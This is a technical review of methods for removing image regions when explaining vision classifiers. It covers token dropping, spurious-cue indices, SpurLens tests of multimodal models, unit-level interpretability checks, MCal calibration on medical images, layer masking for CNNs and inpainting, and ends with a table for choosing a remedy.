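The size of the box affects both indices in ways that make them hard to interpret. M-TSI compares the largest influence outside the box with the largest inside, and a small box leaves many more tokens outside than inside. If the influences were pure noise, the largest of the 196 would lie outside a 20-token box 90% of the time, but outside a 140-token box only 29% of the time. Kang's team takes the higher M-TSI for small objects as a sign that it detects spurious correlations better there, but part of the increase would occur even without spurious correlations. Shuffling the influences at random within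 each image would show how large that part is.

A-TSI has the opposite problem. A value of 0.37, the supervised model's average for the smallest boxes, looks like strong reliance on the object. But if the box covers 40 tokens, the 156 tokens outside it have a combined influence $0.37 \times 156/40 \approx 1.4$ times that of the object. Both indices are also meaningless if the denominator is zero or negative, which can happen when dropping tokens raises the model's confidence.

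Because of redundancy, the method is better at finding compact cues than diffuse ones. A watermark may fit into a few patches, so dropping one of them affects the prediction. If a model recognizes cows by the grass, dropping one patch of grass leaves dozens of others, so each gets a score near zero. A low index therefore doesn't rule out heavy reliance on the background. Dropping the whole background at once would reveal this reliance, but it would also make the input far less like the training data.

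Misclassified images had higher M-TSI values, which the team interprets as a sign that errors often come from unintended cues. However, influence is defined for the true class, so if a model calls a cockatoo a parrot cage, the index shows which patches supported "cockatoo", not which ones led to the mistake.

Kang's team acknowledges that it has no ground truth for which correlations are spurious and that the boxes are only a stand-in for the relevant features. It offers two indirect checks. In one, removing the 20 tokens the team ranked as most influential reduced the supervised model's confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for GradCAM's top 20. This check is circular, as described above, because the team's ranking also came from removing tokens.

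For the other check, the team used a different intervention, adding noise either to the object or to everything else in 4,375 images from 20 classes, and computed a similar ratio. In 60–80% of images, depending on the model and index, the two methods agreed on whether the ratio exceeded 1. If each method independently gave a ratio above 1 for 80% of the images, they would still agree on 68%, so the lower figures may be little better than chance.

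### Asking about an object after dropping it

*SpurLens* instead removes the object and leaves its surroundings. Hosseini and colleagues wanted to know whether multimodal language models report objects because of the context. Llama-3.2, for instance, recognized fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in only 83% of images with unusual settings such as a warehouse.

In the pipeline, GPT-4 first lists things that often appear with an object. For each cue, an object detector then ranks a set of photographs by how clearly the cue is present. For the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, the team asks the model three versions of a yes-or-no question about the object, and keeps the cue with the largest difference in "yes" answers between the two groups. For LLaVA and "bird", the strongest cue was a feeder.

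These comparisons use different photographs, which may differ in more than the cue. Token dropping partly avoids this problem by creating a version of each photograph without its object. The team used pixel-level masks to drop the object's tokens before the vision encoder and asked the same questions, so every "yes" is an error. The table shows the results for COCO next to those for ordinary photographs that never contained the object.

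| "Yes" answers (%) | No object, cue present | No object, cue absent | Object dropped, cue present | Object dropped, cue absent | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 13.5 | 1.8 | 35.3 | 15.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | 18.1 | 3.8 | 34.8 | 15.1 | 4.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 | 40.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

With the object dropped, all three models reported the object more than twice as often when the cue was present as when it was absent. The cue mattered less on HardImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong contextual cues, where all three models made more errors without the cue than they did on COCO. Qwen2-VL answered "yes" for 50.2% of the images with the cue and 37.2% of those without it.

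Even without the cue, dropping the object also produced many more errors than using photographs that never contained it. Hosseini's team thinks this is probably because images with dropped tokens are unlike the training data. That may be part of the reason, but the two sets of photographs also differ in content. A street photographed with a hydrant still has its kerb, pavement and parked cars after the hydrant's tokens are dropped, and the pipeline tracks only one cue at a time. The hole may also reveal the object's shape, and a shadow or reflection outside the mask would remain visible.

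A researcher could separate these explanations by dropping a region of the same size and shape from photographs that never contained the object, then asking the model about the object again. If "yes" answers rose from 1.8% to about 15%, the dropping itself would be the cause. If they hardly rose, the remaining context would be the better explanation. The comparison between images with and without the cue is less affected, because both groups have lost their objects in the same way. However, the gap may be somewhat exaggerated if the team measured it on the same photographs it used to pick the strongest cue.

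The vision encoder also contributes to the bias. The team trained simple classifiers on a vision encoder's averaged outputs, without a language model, and found a gap in recognition of about six percentage points between images with and without the cue. This is similar to the gap for the full Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset. Adding a warning about misleading cues to the question did not remove the models' gap.

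### Testing one unit

The same approach can test claims about what happens inside a network, such as what a single unit responds to. A unit here can be a neuron or a feature from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often describe a unit by the images that activate it most. If these all show dogs' faces, they may label it a "dog snout" unit, although it might respond to dark round shapes or to dogs in general.

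Published tests of this kind use blank or black areas. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) blacked out all the patches on which a unit was inactive, then a growing share of the active ones, and counted how many patches stayed active. In every layer except the last, the number fell in a straight line, as one would expect if the unit responds to each patch separately. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) inserted patches into a blank image and measured how quickly a feature's activation recovered. Patches chosen by tracing their influence on the feature restored it much better than the patches where it was most active, which shows that a feature is not always active at the patches that cause it.

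No published study seems to test a single unit by comparing the effect of dropping a concept's tokens with the effect of dropping matched tokens, so the following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the test.

The first decision is where to read the unit, because dropping a patch also deletes the activation at that patch.

| Where the researcher reads the unit | After dropping the snout |
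|---|---|
| The snout's own patches | No value exists |
| The sum or maximum over all patches | Exists, but may fall just because the snout's values are missing |
| A fixed set of patches kept in every run | Exists and is comparable |
| The class token | Exists and is comparable |

A unit has no activation on a dropped patch, and recording the missing value as zero would make any unit that is active on the snout appear to depend on it. The class token is usually the simplest place to measure a neuron's activation, since each layer applies the same neurons to every token. It is less suitable for many sparse autoencoders. For example, the one in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) was trained on the activation vectors of individual patches, so its features may not mean the same thing on a class token. For such autoencoders, it is better to measure activation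 on a fixed set of kept patches.

Reading a unit at patches that don't show the snout only makes sense if those patches contain information about it, which attention can provide. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. When the researchers copied one object's middle-layer activation from an image with two objects into an image with one, the model's count changed from one to two. The activation at one object's patches thus carried information about the whole image. In the earliest layers, little information has spread between patches, so a unit read away from the snout may show no effect even if it detects snouts perfectly.

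The test then runs as follows:

1. Collect photographs of dogs that played no part in labelling the unit.
2. Mark the patches that the snout touches, say a 3×3 block.
3. Choose several control blocks of the same size and shape in each photograph, some elsewhere on the dog and some in the background. Prefer blocks that receive a similar share of the attention.
4. Read the unit on the full image, with the snout dropped, and with each control block dropped.
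5. For each photograph, subtract the activation with the snout dropped from the average activation with a control block dropped.

Blocks of equal size keep the number of tokens the same, and matching the attention keeps the effect of renormalization similar. Nine patches are under 5% of the image, so the model probably doesn't need fine-tuning for this test.

Suppose that over 100 photographs the unit's average activation at the class token is 3.0 on the full image, 1.2 without the snout and 2.8 without a control block. Dropping the snout lowers the activation by 1.8, but dropping a control block of nine patches also lowers it by 0.2, so the snout itself accounts for 1.6. If this difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across photographs, its standard error is 0.15. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1.3 to 1.9, which is well above zero, so the snout clearly matters more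 than the control blocks.

Other results would need different readings:

| Snout dropped | Control dropped | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | The unit depends on something in the snout's patches |
| Falls | Falls equally | It depends on the dog as a whole, or on having all the tokens |
| Steady | Steady | It doesn't need the snout, or the rest of the dog is enough |
| Steady | Falls | It depends more on another part, such as the ears |
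| Rises | Steady | The snout suppressed it, or attention shifted to patches that activate it |

When the activation falls equally, comparing the two kinds of control block can help explain why. If dropping parts of the dog lowers the activation but dropping background doesn't, the unit probably responds to dogs. If both lower it, the missing tokens themselves may be the cause.

If the activation doesn't change, the label may still be partly right. A unit that responds to either snouts or ears would stay active when only one is dropped, as in the example with two redundant patches. Dropping the snout and ears separately and then together would test for this. If the unit's activation is measured at the snout's own patches, the researcher can keep those patches and drop the ones around them. The activation depends mainly on the snout if it persists, and requires the surrounding patches if it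 disappears.

Even the clearest result shows only that the model relies on something in the snout patches, which also contain a dark nose, some fur and perhaps a tongue. Repeating the test on foxes, black buttons and dogs with pale noses would narrow this down. The hole left by the dropped patches has the same shape for the snout and the controls but a different position, and a hole in the middle of a face may itself be informative.

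The test also doesn't show that the model uses the unit to recognize dogs. To check this, the researcher can drop the snout, restore the unit to its value from the full image, and see whether the score for "dog" recovers. If dropping the snout lowered the score and restoring the unit doesn't raise it, the snout affects the prediction mainly through other parts of the model.

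## When another remedy works better

Token dropping did well in most of the tests described so far, but those tests mostly used photographs of everyday objects. In Sridhar and colleagues' 2026 comparison on medical images, attention masking, which is equivalent to dropping tokens, barely reduced missingness bias and in one case increased it. Other remedies are also needed for convolutional networks, which have no tokens to drop, and for regions much smaller than a patch.

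### A comparison on medical images

The team trained ViT-Base classifiers with 16×16 patches on three datasets: brain MRI scans that show one of three kinds of tumour or none, the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, and BreakHis, a set of microscope images of breast tissue. They removed patches at rates from zero to 15/16 and measured the bias as the KL divergence between class frequencies on masked and intact images, as defined earlier. Sridhar and colleagues report these values in nats, where lower is better:

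| Remedy | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black patches) | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Mean colour instead of black | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
| Attention masking | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.186 |
| Vector scaling | 0.127 | 0.202 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuning on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.0219 |
| MCal | 0.0074 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

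The attention masking, which follows the method of Jain and colleagues, lowered the divergence by 12% on chest X-rays and 18% on breast tissue, but raised it by 19% on brain scans. Fine-tuning lowered the divergence by at least 84% on every dataset. MCal, the team's own method, lowered it by 94–98% without changing the network's weights. Mean-colour filler lowered the divergence on chest X-rays but more than doubled it on breast tissue.

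The row for temperature scaling gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's output scores by the same positive number, which changes the model's confidence but never its top class. The divergence should therefore stay the same, yet it differs from the uncorrected values by 0.001 to 0.005. If that is the usual variation between runs, the effects of attention masking are real but small.

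Some of the team's other results suggest larger discrepancies. On a set of medical exam questions called MedMCQA, temperature scaling raised the divergence from 0.189 to 0.781, which no positive temperature could do. On tables of fetal heart recordings, the team describes using the column mean as filler for both the uncorrected model and the replacement remedy, yet reports different values for the two, 0.106 and 0.070. A difference as small as the one between 0.170 and 0.150 is therefore weak evidence. The gap between attention masking and MCal is far too large for these discrepancies to cast doubt on it.

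Attention masking worked better than token deletion on text. When the language model Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from another medical exam set, MedQA, the divergence was 0.161 with words replaced by a filler string, 0.150 with their tokens deleted, and 0.027 with attention masking. Deleting tokens from a text normally moves later words to earlier positions, as happens to patches in a ViT that assigns positions after deletion. This shift could explain why masking did so much better than deletion.

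### Correcting the output scores

MCal leaves the network alone and corrects its logits. If $z$ is the vector of logits for a masked image, the corrected logits are

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector of offsets, one per class. This is called an *affine map*. With $m$ classes it has $m^2 + m$ parameters, which is only 20 for the four classes of the brain scans.

In an example from Sridhar's team, a scan shows a tumour, but after masking the model gives "healthy" a probability of 70%. The logit for "tumour" is then 0.85 below the logit for "healthy". Adding an offset of 1.25 to the tumour logit raises the probability of a tumour from 30% to 60%. If black patches always raised the logit for "healthy" relative to "tumour" by the same amount, the offset alone would correct the error. The matrix $W$ can also correct distortions that depend on the logits, such as a tendency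 to confuse one kind of tumour with another.

To fit the map, the team takes pairs of an intact image $x$ and a masked version $x'$, and minimizes the cross-entropy between the corrected prediction for $x'$ and the class that the model chose for $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x')}\big[-\ln \mathrm{softmax}_{c(x)}\big(W f(x') + b\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ gives the logits and $c(x)$ is the model's top class for the intact image, so the procedure needs no true labels. The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one, though convexity doesn't guarantee that this loss is the right one to minimize. In the team's timing tests, a run of 5,000 steps took five seconds or less.

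Because the distortion grows with the number of missing patches, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate MCal map for each removal rate, and they apply the one fitted at the rate closest to the input's. This gave MCal an advantage in the comparison, because the fine-tuned network had to handle every rate with one set of weights and had trained only on images where each patch had a 50% chance of removal. They found that a single MCal map for all rates typically does worse than fine-tuning.

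Attention masking was at an even greater disadvantage, because no part of that model had adapted to incomplete images. Token dropping and MCal can be combined, since MCal needs only logits and can correct those of a network with dropped tokens. Comparing token dropping with and without MCal would show how much of the remaining skew an affine map can remove.

Related work corrects a model's confidence instead of its choice of class. Decker, Tresp and Buettner report in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models systematically give unreliable probabilities under the perturbations that explanation methods use. This can distort an explanation even when masking never changes the top class.

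### Whether the bias is superficial

Sridhar's team concludes that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of a model's outputs and not a flaw in its internal representations. Part of this must be right. If masking had destroyed the information that separates the classes, no function of four logits could recover it. The team's accuracy curves show that calibrated models are about as accurate as uncalibrated ones, or more accurate, at each removal rate, including on brain scans. Where calibration raises accuracy, the masked logits still contained useful evidence that the original model's choice of class did not reflect.

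The KL divergence is much weaker evidence, because it depends only on how often each class is predicted. If half of 100 scans show tumours and a model calls 90 of the 100 healthy after masking, the divergence is 0.368 nats. Raising the tumour offset until the model calls exactly 50 scans healthy brings the divergence to zero, whether or not the 40 scans reclassified as tumours actually show them. Even if the masked logits were pure noise, the divergence could be zero with an accuracy of 50%.

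MCal's training also pushes directly towards a good result on this measure. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each offset is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{softmax}_y\big(W f(x') + b\big)\big] = \Pr\big(c(x) = y\big)$$

The average corrected probability of each class on masked images equals that class's share of the predictions on intact images. The KL divergence compares those shares with how often each class is the top prediction on masked images, so a close match is unsurprising but not guaranteed. If every masked scan gets a 60% probability of "healthy" and 40% of "tumour", the averages can be correct while the model still labels every scan healthy.

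A more serious objection is that the map is trained to predict the model's answer for the intact image, even when the mask has hidden the evidence for that answer. Suppose 50 of 100 scans show a tumour, and the mask hides it in 25 of those, which then produce the same logits as the 50 healthy scans. The best calibrated prediction for all 75 is a one-in-three chance of a tumour. If the original model gives 95% when a tumour is visible and 5% when none is visible, hiding the tumour lowers its prediction by 90 percentage points. After calibration, the drop is only about 62 points, assuming that the prediction for the intact scan stays at 95%.

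One third is the correct probability that the model will find a tumour in the full scan, but it does not measure how strongly the model reacts to the tumour. Surrogates raise the same problem, but a surrogate can use everything in the visible patches to infer what is missing. MCal has only the logits, so it can infer much less.

Correcting the class frequencies may also do little for explanations. LIME's ridge regression is linear in the recorded logits. Let $\beta^{(j)}$ be the patch scores that LIME gives for class $j$ with the original model. If a single map corrects all the samples, the new scores for class $y$ are

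$$\tilde\beta^{(y)} = \sum_j W_{yj}\, \beta^{(j)}$$

Adding a constant to every recorded logit changes only the regression's intercept, so a correction made by offsets alone can remove a strong skew towards "healthy" without altering any patch score. The explanation changes only through $W$, which mixes the original explanations for the different classes. If each removal rate has its own map, the offset varies with the number of missing patches, but this mostly raises or lowers all the patch scores together. Explanations computed from probabilities do depend on the offsets.

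Sridhar's team tested explanations of the brain scans using LIME and SHAP (a family of methods that estimate Shapley values). They measured *sufficiency*, the drop in the predicted class's score when only the top-ranked patches remain, and *sensitivity*, the drop when those patches are removed. Both were lower after calibration. The team interprets the lower sufficiency as a sign of better rankings and the lower sensitivity as a sign of a more robust model.

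Neither conclusion is secure. The plotted drops are far greater than 1, so they must be differences in logits, not probabilities. A map that halved every logit would halve both measures without changing any ranking. Lower sensitivity is also ambiguous, because in the top-k ablation test it would count against an explanation. A model that keeps its answer after losing the top-k features may be more robust, or it may have learned to return the intact image's answer without them. Comparing the two sets of rankings on the same model, with the same removal method, would avoid both problems.

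The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the team's. For these models, a correction that takes little compute can remove most of the skew in class frequencies without reducing accuracy. It remains uncertain how closely the correction reproduces the effect of truly removing a region.

The team acknowledges several limits of its own:

- MCal needs logits for intact and masked inputs, which some commercial models do not provide.
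- It can overfit when there are many classes.
- It corrects missingness bias only, and leaves other biases in the model or data.
- An affine map may not be enough for some kinds of model.
- The training loss differs from the KL measure, which has no usable gradient because it counts top classes.

For models available only through a commercial interface, the evidence is still anecdotal. The team applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini on selected MedQA questions. In one question, about a drug that can cause blood in the urine, calibration raised LIME's score for "hematuria", the medical term for this symptom. The team says medical experts need to check the result and further tests must establish whether it reflects the model's reasoning.

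### Why medical models may differ

The medical results seem to contradict Jain and colleagues, who found that dropping tokens largely prevented a skew in class frequencies on ImageNet. Some of the difference may come from what the classes mean. The brain-scan dataset has a class for scans without a tumour, whereas ImageNet has no class for photographs with nothing in them. When the patches showing a tumour are dropped, "no tumour" is a reasonable prediction from those that remain.

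An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the four brain-scan classes are equally common and an ideal removal method hides the tumour completely in 30% of the scans that have one. A model that reports exactly what is visible will then call 47.5% of all scans tumour-free, and 17.5% each of the three kinds of tumour. The divergence from the original 25% each is

$$0.475 \ln \frac{0.475}{0.25} + 3 \times 0.175 \ln \frac{0.175}{0.25} = 0.118$$

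This happens to equal the brain-scan value for black patches in the team's table. A removal method with no bias could therefore score no better than black patches on this measure. A method could get close to zero only if the model still predicted tumours in scans where no tumour is visible.

Lost content is only part of the explanation, because the team also showed scans that the model called healthy while the tumour was still visible. To separate the effect of lost content from bias, a researcher could split the masked images by whether the lesion remained visible and compute the divergence for each group. A skew among images with a visible lesion is much better evidence of bias.

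Other differences between the datasets may also contribute:

- Lesions are often smaller than the objects in ImageNet photographs, as noted earlier, so random removal is more likely to hide all the evidence in a scan.
- Brain scans already have black areas around the head. Black patches are then less unusual as inputs, but the model may associate them with tissue-free background.
- With few classes, a small shift in the scores in one direction can move a large share of the predictions into the same class.
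- Medical images often vary less than ImageNet photographs. Sridhar and colleagues point this out themselves, and add that nobody knows how missingness bias depends on a dataset's variability and a model's architecture.

High removal rates also matter. At 15/16, a ViT with 196 patches keeps only about 12, far outside the range where an untuned network handles dropped tokens well. The X-ray results of Covert and colleagues, described earlier, support this. The medical comparison is therefore a good reason not to rely on an untuned ViT for sparse scans, but it is much weaker evidence about dropping a few patches from a photograph.

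MCal's success may not carry over to ImageNet either. With 1,000 classes, the full map has 1,001,000 parameters, so it would need a great many pairs of images to avoid overfitting. The team suggests regularization, or restricting $W$ to its diagonal, which leaves 2,000 parameters. But the diagonal version is the same as vector scaling, which increased the divergence on two of the three image datasets in the team's comparison. Unless vector scaling was fitted less favourably in that comparison, most of MCal's benefit seems to depend on the off-diagonal entries, which the diagonal version lacks.

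### Layer masking for convolutional networks

An ordinary convolutional network can't skip a region of its grid, but *layer masking*, by Balasubramanian and Feizi, comes close. It carries the mask through the network alongside the image, so that each layer distinguishes visible cells from missing ones. For a convolutional or pooling layer with a window of $k \times k$ cells, it works as follows:

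1. Set the missing cells of the layer's input to zero.
2. Fill a band $k$ cells wide along the inside edge of the hole, one ring at a time. Each cell gets the average of its neighbours that are visible or already filled.
3. Run the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask by max pooling with the same window and step size, so that an output cell counts as visible if any cell in its window was visible.

Step 2 is called *neighbour padding*. If a missing cell touches three visible cells with values 4, 5 and 9, it gets the value 6. Without the padding, the hole's border would appear as a bright line in the output.

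Step 4 makes the hole shrink slightly at each such layer. The first layer of a ResNet-50 has a window of seven pixels and moves two pixels at a time, so a hole 16 pixels wide becomes five cells wide instead of eight. Discarding every output whose window touches the hole would make the holes grow instead, and the visible part of the image could quickly vanish.

The remaining layers need smaller changes. Layers that treat each cell separately need only keep missing cells at zero. Where a shortcut connection adds two grids, a cell stays visible only if it is visible in both. The final average covers only visible cells, for the same reason that a transformer without a class token should average only the tokens it kept.

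The method leaves the network's weights unchanged and uses no information from the hidden pixels. The padding is still a kind of filler, but the method recomputes it from the visible surroundings at every layer.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the method on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction of 16×16 patches removed, which is the average accuracy over all removal rates:

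| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

With random removal, average accuracy is more than three times as high with layer masking as with black patches, and the network still classifies over 70% of the images correctly when half of each image is missing. Class entropy rises from 2.574 to 5.651 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 13 classes to one over about 285.

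The ranking of the rows is at least as informative as their values. Random removal does the most damage with black or grey filler, but with layer masking, removing the most salient patches first does the most damage, as it should. Layer masking therefore passes the test that the plain ResNet-50 failed earlier with black patches.

Most of the benefit of layer masking comes from the padding. Averaged over several ways of dividing up the image and all three orders of removal, accuracy was 0.388 with black fill, 0.440 with grey fill and 0.560 with layer masking. Carrying the mask through every layer but padding with zeros gave only 0.450. Masking just the first two residual blocks, with proper padding, gave 0.510, so a partial implementation can still be worthwhile.

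Layer masking has the greatest advantage over grey filler when the removed regions are scattered squares. When irregular segments from the Quickshift algorithm were removed at random, layer masking scored 0.551 and grey 0.463. These segments follow the outlines of objects and look less like a crossword, so the filler does less harm.

Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. The team ran LIME on 512 images with each removal method, then removed the 20 highest-scoring patches and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. Accuracy was 70.1% for explanations made with black patches, 60.9% with grey and 33.4% with layer masking. The test always used grey filler, so any advantage from sharing its removal method would have gone to the grey explanations, but they did much worse than those made with layer masking. This makes the result more convincing than if each set of explanations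 had been tested with the method used to make it.

Layer masking doesn't suit every convolutional network. On random patches, plain grey filler averaged 0.723 for a ResNet-50 trained with grey-filled augmentations, compared with 0.605 for layer masking. For EfficientNet, trained similarly, the figures were 0.661 and 0.561. These networks have learned to ignore grey areas, but their training didn't include padded holes. Grey may still reveal an object's outline, as the broken-mask control showed, so layer masking can remain the better choice for objects with a distinctive shape, even with these networks.

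Balasubramanian and Feizi found that DeiT models remained more robust than ResNets even when the ResNets used layer masking, so a researcher who is free to choose the network has little reason to prefer a ResNet for this purpose. But someone who has to explain an existing ResNet can use layer masking without retraining it.

One clear advantage of layer masking over token dropping is that it works on individual pixels. It can remove sunglasses along their exact outline and leave the nose and ears intact, whereas token dropping has to remove every patch the sunglasses overlap. The mask becomes coarser in deeper layers, because each cell covers more of the image, but hidden pixels stay hidden throughout.

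### Filling the hole with a generated image

*Inpainting* uses a generative model to fill the removed region with realistic content. The classifier then receives a complete image, with no black squares or missing tokens, so the method works with any architecture and needs no access to the classifier's internals. Training the generative model can take a lot of compute, and Sridhar and colleagues note that inpainting may introduce its own artefacts.

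The main danger, as Balasubramanian and Feizi point out with the earlier example of the dog's snout, is that the generative model may restore what the researcher removed. The classifier's prediction then hardly changes, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the snout didn't matter. A more realistic generator is more likely to restore the snout, because a realistic image of a dog includes one.

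Inpainting is better suited to estimating the classifier's expected prediction on the full image given only the visible part, which is also what surrogates learn. The researcher averages the classifier's predictions over many plausible fillings, sampled in proportion to how likely they are. This uses the original classifier rather than a surrogate, but each masked image requires many runs of both the generator and the classifier. With only one filling, the result depends on what the generator happened to produce. To test whether the classifier relies on an object, the researcher needs fillings that omit the object and should check each one, by eye or with an object detector, before using it.

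### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends first on what the researcher can access or change. Token dropping and layer masking require access to a network's internal computation but not to its training. Surrogates require trainable weights, MCal requires only logits, and inpainting can work with only the predicted class. Whether an untuned network is good enough then depends on the size of the region and the removal rate. A fraction such as a quarter is a rough guide from a few datasets, so it is worth checking on the model in question.

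| Network and access | What is removed | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ViT, internals accessible | Whole patches, under about a quarter of the image | Token dropping without fine-tuning | Loss of patches that serve as attention sinks |
| Standard ViT, trainable weights | Larger parts of the image, or many sparse samples for an explanation | Surrogate fine-tuned with dropped tokens | Inference of the missing content from its context |
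| Standard ViT, any access | A detail much smaller than a patch | Inpainting, checked by eye | Restoration of the detail |
| Swin or a similar hierarchical transformer, internals accessible | Blocks that stay together through every merge | Attention masking | Windows with no visible tokens |
| Convolutional network trained without erased or grey areas, internals accessible | Regions of any shape | Layer masking | Unfamiliar inputs at high removal rates |
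| Convolutional network trained with grey-filled augmentations | Scattered patches, or objects without a telling outline | Grey filler | Recognition of the object from its outline |
| Any classifier with few classes, logits only | Any region, at known removal rates | MCal, reported beside the uncorrected result | Return of the original answer without the evidence |
| Any classifier, predicted class only | A single object or region | Several different inpaintings | Dependence on what the generator draws |
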